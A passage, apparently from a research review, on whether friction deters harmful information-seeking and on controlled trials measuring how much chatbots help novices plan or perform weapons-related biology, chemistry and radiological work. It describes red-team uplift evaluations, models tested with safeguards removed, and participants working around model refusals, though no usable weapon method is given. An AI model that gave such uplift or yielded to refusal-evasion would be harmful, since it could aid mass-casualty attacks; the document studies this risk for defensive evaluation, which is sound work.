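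More recent evidence comes from Google, which has shown a box above the results of such searches since 2013. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues studied a change to the box's wording in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026). In most countries the old box mainly told people how to report abuse material. In February 2025 Google replaced it in several countries with one that emphasized the consequences of looking for such material and linked to confidential help. The box had been appearing about 20 million times a month, including false alarms such as searches by people following up a news story.

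Umbach and colleagues compared about 700,000 search sessions in nine countries where Google showed the new box with about 370,000 in five countries where it showed no box. Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the change over time in the second group to estimate what would have happened in the first group without the new box. The share of sessions in which someone searched for abuse material again was 3.8 percentage points lower than that estimate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). When they compared only European countries, the reduction was 5.6 points.

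The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the researchers had only a few weeks of data from before the change to check this. A third comparison, between languages within the same countries, failed that check. The comparison group also looked more restrained for a time after police in Denmark arrested a former politician, because many Danes made a single search about the case.

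Even so, the direction of the result is fairly convincing, and its small size is unsurprising because the study compares one warning with another. The effect of having any warning at all could be much larger. About 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help, a lower rate than for suicide-related warnings, but this still came to some 5,000 sessions in the sample.

Umbach and colleagues also could not see what people did after leaving Google. They could not tell from the company's logs whether someone closed the page in alarm or closed it to open Tor. They followed people only within a session, which can last from a few minutes to a day, so they don't know who came back the following week.

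A similar box could appear above searches for explosives, but it would be harder to write. "This is illegal" is true for almost everyone who looks for abuse images, but not for most people who read about explosives, at least in the United States. An expert would know that, and a warning that is usually wrong may soon lose its effect. It would also be harder to offer help, because there is no well-known number to call for someone who is thinking about building a bomb.

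### Fear of being watched

Warnings about tracing and arrest deter people partly because they suggest that somebody is watching. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave people around the world a similar signal when he disclosed that the agency was collecting internet users' data on a vast scale. Web pages were as easy to reach as before, but some may have seemed riskier to visit.

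*Chilling Effects*, by Jonathon Penney (2016), tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the disclosures. Views dropped abruptly, and the longer-term trend changed too. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, studied Google searches for 282 terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. Searches fell for the terms that raters thought might get a person into trouble with the US government.

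Lawyers call this a chilling effect, meaning that people avoid something lawful because they fear the authorities will hold it against them. News events complicate both comparisons. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably led many people to read about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. But the two studies used different data and their results agree. They are also consistent with the decoy experiment, in which random assignment rules out the news as an explanation. The warning that police could trace an internet address was one of the two most effective messages in that experiment.

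Some people reacted strongly to the Pornhub warning as well. Scanlan and colleagues read the helpline's notes on callers who seemed to have come from the site. Several were panicking, afraid they were on a watch list or would go to jail, and some said they would never look at pornography again. Others were annoyed and wanted the helpline staff to remove the warning from their screens.

Fear, like other friction, also deters people who mean no harm. Almost everyone who reads an encyclopedia article about a terrorist group is a student, a journalist or merely curious, so if views of such an article fall, nearly all the lost readers are harmless, even if the few dangerous ones were deterred too.

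### Getting round a block

The Chinese government has used friction on a far larger scale than any search company. According to the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, the government blocks many foreign websites, slows others down, hides search results and deletes individual posts. In 2014 people could get past the national firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad. VPNs were cheap or free, and using one was not illegal.

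Most people in mainland China didn't go to the trouble of getting around the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that the share of internet users who posted on Twitter each day was about 65 times as high in Hong Kong, which was outside the firewall, as in mainland China. This was a rough estimate based on location-tagged posts, and Hong Kong differs from the mainland in other ways, but the gap is so large that the inconvenience of the firewall probably explains a good part of it.

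On September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. In a sample of posts tagged with a location there, the number of people using Instagram each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who remained could use it only by evading the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place in the Chinese iPhone download rankings. Hobbs and Roberts estimated that between 8 and 16 million people were getting past the firewall to use Instagram.

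Those who stayed had received more comments and likes than those who left, so they had more to lose. Getting a VPN was no easier on September 29 than the day before. Many of these people had put up with the firewall for years, but got round it within a day once it cut them off from something they used all the time. The same obstacle can therefore stop almost everyone or only half, depending on how much they want what it blocks.

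They also found things they had not been looking for. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the accounts that these users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Few new users mentioned politics on their first day, but by the second day new users were discussing the Hong Kong protests about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

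Hobbs and Roberts expect this kind of backfire mainly when a block is sudden, when what it removes is hard to replace, and when people are unlikely to be punished for evading it. Removing a bomb manual from a search engine meets the first condition at most, since very few people read one every day and would miss it. Blocking a whole service that people use for ordinary purposes could meet all three.

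### When the obstacle goes away

Nearly all of these studies looked at what happened when someone added an obstacle, but the worry about chatbots is that they remove one. Removing an obstacle may not simply reverse the effect of adding it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) tested removal directly, in an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing.

The researchers first set aside 331 students who already paid for a way round the firewall, then randomly chose about two-thirds of the rest to receive 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. The service was fast, took less than a minute to set up, and then worked automatically. A randomly chosen part of this group also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news.

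Among students who got only the free access, 55% activated it. When Chen and Yang gave away accounts on a Chinese video service in the same way, 86% of the winners activated theirs within a week. The students who regularly used the uncensored connection spent over an hour a day on foreign websites, but fewer than 5% of them regularly visited foreign news sites. So removing almost all the friction had almost no effect on the reading the government most wanted to prevent.

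Fear of being monitored doesn't seem to explain why the students read so little foreign news. Although the service disclosed in its terms that it logged their activity, about 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to view pornography at least once. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated how much they would value foreign news, because they had hardly ever read any.

The results of the encouragement support this. For two months the researchers sent students newsletters about blocked news sites, and the students' reading hardly changed. For the next two months they sent quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and those who had activated the service began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on that site. Much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and at the end about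 23% of the encouraged group paid to keep their access.

The students in the Beijing experiment did not start reading foreign news as soon as access became easy. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument about chatbots, which assumes that many people want dangerous information and that only the effort of searching holds them back. Most people who use chatbots have no wish to hurt anyone, and the experiment gives little reason to think that easier access would make them start looking for ways to do it.

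But some students had already paid for a VPN, so demand varies, and we can learn little from an average over 1,800 students about the rare person who wants to cause harm. The quizzes also suggest that a small push towards particular material can have a lasting effect where availability alone has none. A chatbot might provide that kind of push if it brought up a dangerous method that the user had not asked about. The comparison is limited, though, because the students in the Beijing experiment only had to read the news and needed no skill to use what they found.

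## Controlled trials on paper: answering questions and writing plans with and without a chatbot

Someone who finds a virology paper may not understand it, let alone be able to turn it into a plan, whereas the students in Beijing could read foreign news as soon as they reached it. To measure how much a chatbot helps with this, researchers have run controlled trials in which people answer technical questions or plan a hypothetical attack, some with a language model and some without. Participants work only on paper and handle nothing dangerous. The first trials found little or no benefit. Some later ones found a large benefit, but a trial with more than 500 participants found a material benefit for only one of four kinds of weapon.

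### How the trials work

Researchers recruit people, often novices, and usually assign them at random to one of two groups that do the same task. The control group can use only search engines and websites, while the other group can also use a language model. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated or technical ones might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't tell whether the model or the people explained the scores. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly if the groups are large enough. When the work needs judging, experts score it without knowing which group produced it, so their opinions of chatbots can't affect the scores.

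Researchers report the resulting uplift either as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can give different impressions. A rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 50% to 60% are both gains of ten percentage points, but the first triples the starting figure and the second multiplies it by 1.2.

These trials miss part of what friction does. The argument for friction is largely that it makes people give up, but participants in a trial have agreed to spend hours on a task and are usually paid for it. Of the 100 people who took part in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 98 finished in the time allowed. A trial like this can show whether people who keep going do better work with a chatbot, but not how many more people would keep going if the work were easier.

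### Why a model's own score is not uplift

AI companies often report how well a model answers questions by itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% of the questions right, while virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1%, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Models have improved so fast that many older tests are no longer useful for comparing them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models soon approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, but not yet on the virology test.

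These scores are useful because a model that gets the answers wrong can't be much help. But they don't measure uplift, which is what a person gains from using the model. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a good answer, or may be able to find the same answer online. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has argued that judging the risk requires testing real people and comparing the model with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

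People using a model often do worse than the model does alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models. The novices scored 25% on a molecular biology test, while the best model scored 49% on its own.

The contrast is starker for Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, against a reference score of 31% for expert biologists. Yet when ten novices spent five hours writing a laboratory plan with an early version of Beam, nine scored zero. One reason may be that a test question sets out a problem and several statements to judge, whereas somebody writing a plan has to work out what the problems are.

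### The first trials

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with students who were not scientists. Within an hour, chatbots had named pathogens that might cause a pandemic and suggested ways to obtain them. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show how far the students would have got in an hour with a search engine.

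The RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, added that comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The researchers had 15 teams plan a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. The main comparison involved 12 of the teams and four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Eight experts scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility, then discussed their disagreements and rescored the plans. The researchers combined the two scores so that a plan needed to do well on both to get a high overall score.

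The teams with a model averaged 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was sound enough for an attacker to act on.

But 12 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The results of the other three teams, all of which had a model, suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last of the 15. The remaining team came first. Its members were skilled at getting round a model's refusals, but they got their biology mainly from reading scientific papers. The experts also scored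 their plan without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' average score by more than half a point.

The models of summer 2023 refused many questions, and some teams went back to Google. One team complained that its model "just saves time" and had nothing that wasn't already in the literature. Saving time may hardly affect the score of people who have 80 hours to work, but it could be decisive for someone who would otherwise give up after an hour.

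OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, and gave them five research tasks about stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a standard correction for making many comparisons, which makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

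This is only weak evidence that experts gain more than students, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time. Tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average, and participants with the model opened fewer web pages but didn't finish sooner. This is weak evidence against the idea that chatbots make this work quicker, at least for the models of the time and for people paid to be thorough. OpenAI was surprised by how easily participants found dangerous material online without AI.

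Walsh (2024) warned that the RAND and OpenAI studies were too limited for their findings to be conclusive. OpenAI pointed out that the usual statistical tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but in safety testing a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### Answering questions

The strongest evidence of a large gain comes from Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one longer task each, with or without models. The study had eight sets of tasks, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.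 The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. The figures probably differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%. The effect is large on either measure, but it varied a lot between tasks.

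| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA design task requiring programming | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The controls scored low on the first two tests partly because the marking was strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Someone ticking boxes at random would be right about 6% of the time with four statements and almost never with ten, so the controls may not have done much better than guessing on the virology test. Almost any real help would raise such a low score by a large multiple, so the gain of about 23 percentage points is more informative than the ratio.

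On most task sets, people with models improved with more time, while the scores of people without them hardly changed. This suggests that the controls were held back less by the tedium of searching than by not understanding what they found. Research on online obscurity would class the first problem as one of search visibility and the second as one of clarity.

The models also seem to have helped people fix mistakes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the share of responses that corrected major errors was 37 percentage points higher when people had models, although the confidence interval is very wide, from 6 to 67. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, while far more chose explanations of concepts. They may have undervalued error detection, which is the help the washing machine's owner got when the motor hummed.

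On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet. This doesn't mean the novices had become as capable as the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have scored well above the novices if they had used the same models.

On many task sets, the models did even better working alone. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. People seem to have sometimes rejected correct answers from the models. If so, uplift could grow without any improvement in the models, as people learn when to trust them. That growth has a limit, because a novice who always defers will also repeat the model's mistakes.

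The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

Models gave no advantage on the long-form virology task. Participants received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the work a model would have saved. If they are right, models help partly by finding the right source, a task that search engines can also make easier or harder. But the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result could have other causes.

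Many of the results come from only a few people answering many questions, because the ten participants without scientific backgrounds supplied the answers to the written tests. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, unlike an ordinary beginner.

### Writing plans

Writing a plan is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it is harder to score. Anthropic has run several such trials. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The controls had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven AI companies, listed this trial and none from the other six. It presumably counted only recent models,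 since OpenAI had run its own trial in 2024.

People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the controls, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.70 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives both ratios in a comparison of earlier studies. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safety rules, but the groups were so small that one or two gifted planners could account for much of the difference.

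Anthropic later tested people with more training. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a 1.97-fold gain among PhD-level participants who planned how to reconstruct a virus. In 2026 it published a trial of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but no plan was fully viable.

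The ratio was about 1.7 in the Mythos Preview trial and 2.53 in the Opus 4 trial. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the newer model helps less, because the participants and tasks had changed and a higher control score leaves less room for improvement. If the controls score 0.37, even a perfect plan scores only 2.7 times as high.

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial, with 527 participants, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (A radiological weapon exposes people to radiation without a nuclear explosion.) For all but the nuclear tasks, participants needed at least one relevant college course, and nobody could hold a degree in the subject. The researchers left out complete beginners because they couldn't act on a model's advice, and experts because they would hardly need it.

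Each participant received a scenario, a limited budget and a one-page profile of the imaginary attacker. Two groups planned for six hours, one with only a search engine and the other with an unreleased model. A third group planned without the model, then spent four hours on another day revising their plans with it. The design separates what Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift, which is help in creating a plan, from revisionist uplift, which is help in improving an existing one.

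Two independent technical experts and two operational experts rated each plan, and others joined in when the ratings were far apart. Staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" to keep the raters from guessing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues list 46 technical and 32 operational experts in the method section, a total of 78, but mention 67 in the conclusion. Double counting could explain the difference, because they say that the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were largely the same people. If all 11 were the same, the total would be 67.

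Uplift counted as material if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of a rating scale's range, both for creating plans and for revising them. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and Gupta and colleagues describe them as slightly above it. The most notable gains were in the technical quality of plans written with the model from the start. Biological plans were the least concerning.

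The raters also judged the model's instructions to be expert-level or better for 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without making people's plans much better than the internet would. Perhaps the participants already had enough good material on chemical weapons, or six hours was too short to make use of the instructions.

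In the revision half of the trial, nobody returned for a second day to revise a plan without the model, so the comparison mixes the model's help with the benefit of four more hours and a fresh look. This should exaggerate the measured uplift from revising with the model. The chemical plans, for instance, showed some operational improvement on revision, but extra time alone might account for it.

After the trial, Amazon trained the model further on examples that targeted the radiological problem and updated its content filter. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. This suggests that a developer can find a specific kind of uplift and reduce it before release. But part of the protection comes from a filter that Amazon runs, and people who download an open-weight model can leave such a filter out.

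### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Task | Safeguards | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams | Attack plan | On | 0.22 points lower with a model, not significant |
| OpenAI | 100 | Research tasks | Off for experts, on for students | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher, not significant |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Acquisition plan | Off | 2.53-fold |
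| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Test questions and computing tasks | On | 4.16-fold |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Attack plan | Before targeted mitigation | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift estimates directly because the studies measure such different things. The differences between the studies can still help explain their results.

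The type of task probably explains much of why Zhang and colleagues found a large gain in biology and Gupta and colleagues found no material one. A model can supply the single right answer to a test question, but a plan is a series of decisions, and one bad decision can undo the rest. A participant might therefore get much better at several steps and still produce a plan that experts consider hopeless. By the same reasoning, the gains should shrink further when people have to do the physical work, and they have done so in the laboratory trials so far.

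Better models are the obvious explanation for the increase since 2024, but the trials in the table can't establish how much of it comes from the models. GPT-4 and the models in the RAND study date from 2023, and Opus 4 and o3 date from 2025. No trial gave the same task to similar people with both a 2023 model and a 2025 one, and the later studies also changed the task, the scoring and the participants.

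Safeguards probably lowered some of the early results. The RAND teams and OpenAI's students lost time to refusals, while Anthropic's participants faced none. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with ordinary safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Testing with safeguards off makes sense for a developer because it shows what would happen if they failed, but the result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what customers will do.

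Whether a gain counts as uplift also depends on the threshold. OpenAI scored accuracy from 1 to 10, so the 10% rule that Gupta and colleagues used would require a gain of 0.9 points. The experts' gain of 0.88 would have just missed it, even if it had been statistically significant. The gain that Zhang and colleagues found on the Virology Capabilities Test is more than twice what the rule requires. Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview would also meet the 10% requirement.

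Gupta and colleagues also compared the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with a threshold drawn from the record of real plots. Three of 42 known radiological plots, or about 7%, had led to the use of an agent, whereas the experts gave the model-assisted plans an average chance of 23%. The experts therefore thought fairly well of the plans, but without a control group, the comparison doesn't show what the model contributed. The threshold is also fragile because it rests on only three cases.

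A small trial can easily miss a real effect, which is the main reason to be cautious about the RAND result. And if a small trial reports a large ratio, luck may have inflated it. The study by Gupta and colleagues had about 120 to 140 people for each kind of weapon, so it is much less prone to either problem, and its mostly negative results deserve more weight than the earlier ones. But these newer results apply to one unnamed model and to people who had six hours.

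### What should the control group be allowed to use?

In 2022, researchers could set up an internet-only control group by doing little more than giving people a browser. Search engines have since begun writing AI answers, so researchers now have to work to keep AI out. In OpenAI's trial, controls could be disqualified for using the AI features in Google's search engine. Zhang and colleagues had their controls use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI summaries that now appear above ordinary results. Hardly anyone chooses to search this way, so the control group represents a kind of internet user who is becoming rare.

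An internet-only control is still the right comparison for measuring how much language models have added in total to what the web already offered. It is less useful for measuring what one more model adds when people already have several. Such a control is also getting harder to run well. If some control participants secretly use AI, the trial will understate the uplift. If people have lost the habit of searching without AI, the control group will do worse than searchers of a few years ago, and the trial will overstate the uplift. In 2024, about half of the students in OpenAI's trial already used language models every day.

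Reflection AI's trial of Beam used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as the baseline. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used only Beam and ten used only Kimi K3, so the trial had no internet-only group.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but nearly everyone scored zero, including eight of the ten people with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

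Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. For the average participant this is reasonable even without an internet-only control group. Nobody can score below zero, so the average gain over a search engine in this sample can't have been more than 6.6 points. But an attack needs only one capable person, and an average can hide that person. One of the ten novices with Kimi K3 got much further than the rest. Without a control group, the study can't show whether that person would have done as well with a search engine, and ten people are too few to show how common such a person is.

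It makes sense to compare Beam with Kimi K3 because anyone can already download Kimi K3. If Beam is less helpful to an attacker, releasing it should add little risk. But, as with any measure of marginal risk, a series of such comparisons can miss a large total increase in risk compared with a search engine.

A trial can avoid this by using both baselines. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial that seems to be separate from the one above. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the controls to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent that could carry out tasks for them. In the same trial, people working with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, and people working with Mythos Preview made 4.3.

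## Controlled trials in the laboratory, and what forecasters expected

Even a plan with few errors still has to be carried out. Few studies have tested in a real laboratory whether chatbots help people do this, because such studies are slow and expensive. In the largest, novices with chatbots were no more likely to finish a demanding series of tasks than novices with only the internet, although they tended to get further before they stopped. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and it used models from 2025.

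### 153 novices and eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

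The tasks modelled the main stages of creating a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that cannot replicate on its own, and measure an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all of them.

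Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a statement of each goal, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked and were paid by the hour.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

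Firewalls blocked the control group's access to chatbots and to AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Participants could read online forums but could not post on them or email or message anyone. They therefore couldn't ask other people questions, which is the part of ordinary internet use most like using a chatbot. The control group might have done better with that help, so the rule should, if anything, exaggerate the benefit of a chatbot.

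### What they managed

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people with only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with four people with models. Hong and colleagues tested only whether the models helped (a one-sided test). If the models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

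The biggest gap was in cell culture, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). Model users also succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (P = 0.025). The cell culture result is suggestive but not conclusive, because leaving out the people who dropped out loses some of the protection of random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

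The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the control group completed every step except the final one in DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. In a statistical analysis that accounted for this, the probability that AI models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

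More people in the model group started the tasks, which fits the idea that chatbots remove early obstacles. However, similar numbers in each group dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 of the 77 people with models and 12 of the 76 without. The two groups also reported similar levels of effort and frustration. This is some of the only evidence on whether chatbots stop people from giving up, but the participants were paid to attend.

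Individual ability seems to have mattered a great deal. At least five people in the internet-only group and at least four in the group with models succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, so the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Differences in earlier biology experience had no visible effect, though almost everyone had little of it.

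About one novice in 17 completed the core tasks, with or without a chatbot. That figure overstates how many could create a virus on their own, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and treated each task separately. But a determined person could spend much longer than the trial's 156 hours.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the tasks, and with so few successes, chance can easily hide a real effect.

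A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ depends on the desired power. If models really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the term in square brackets is about 0.176 and the squared difference is about 0.0044. For 80% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 6.2 with a one-sided test, so each group needs roughly 250 people. With the more common two-sided test, it is about 7.8, so each group needs roughly 320. The trial's groups were less than a third of either size.

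In a similar calculation after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%. They put the chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%, at 73%.

Model users were 0.79 times as likely as the others to complete the core tasks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't show whether the model helped or hindered them. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, such as a fivefold increase in the number of novices who finish.

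The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single analysis and estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is probably the trial's most informative number, though the researchers chose the method only after seeing how few people had finished. The top of the interval is below the 4.16-fold gain that novices made on paper tasks, but the two figures are different kinds of ratio and aren't strictly comparable.

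### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory, and some of the evidence supports it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Between the second and eighth weeks, model users became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

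But cell culture doesn't fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it. Participants had much more trouble with DNA assembly, and part of that task is choosing the right pieces and materials, which is closer to answering a question than to working with one's hands. The models often got these choices wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

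Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, because a better chatbot might help novices who failed after being told to use the wrong materials, even if it may not do much for those who lacked hands-on skill.

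Better advice helps only if it reaches the person doing the experiment. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. People who used the models more did not do noticeably better at cell culture, but the trial may still understate how much the same models could help a practised user.

Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports this, since some complete beginners finished, but about 94% of the participants didn't, even with the equipment and materials provided. Experienced laboratory workers may also have forgotten how hard the foundational skills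 were to learn, as the virologists who tried to predict the trial's results seem to have done.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Before the Massachusetts trial, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a pilot with ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. The task was to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common exercise that takes about three days. Five employees had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model.

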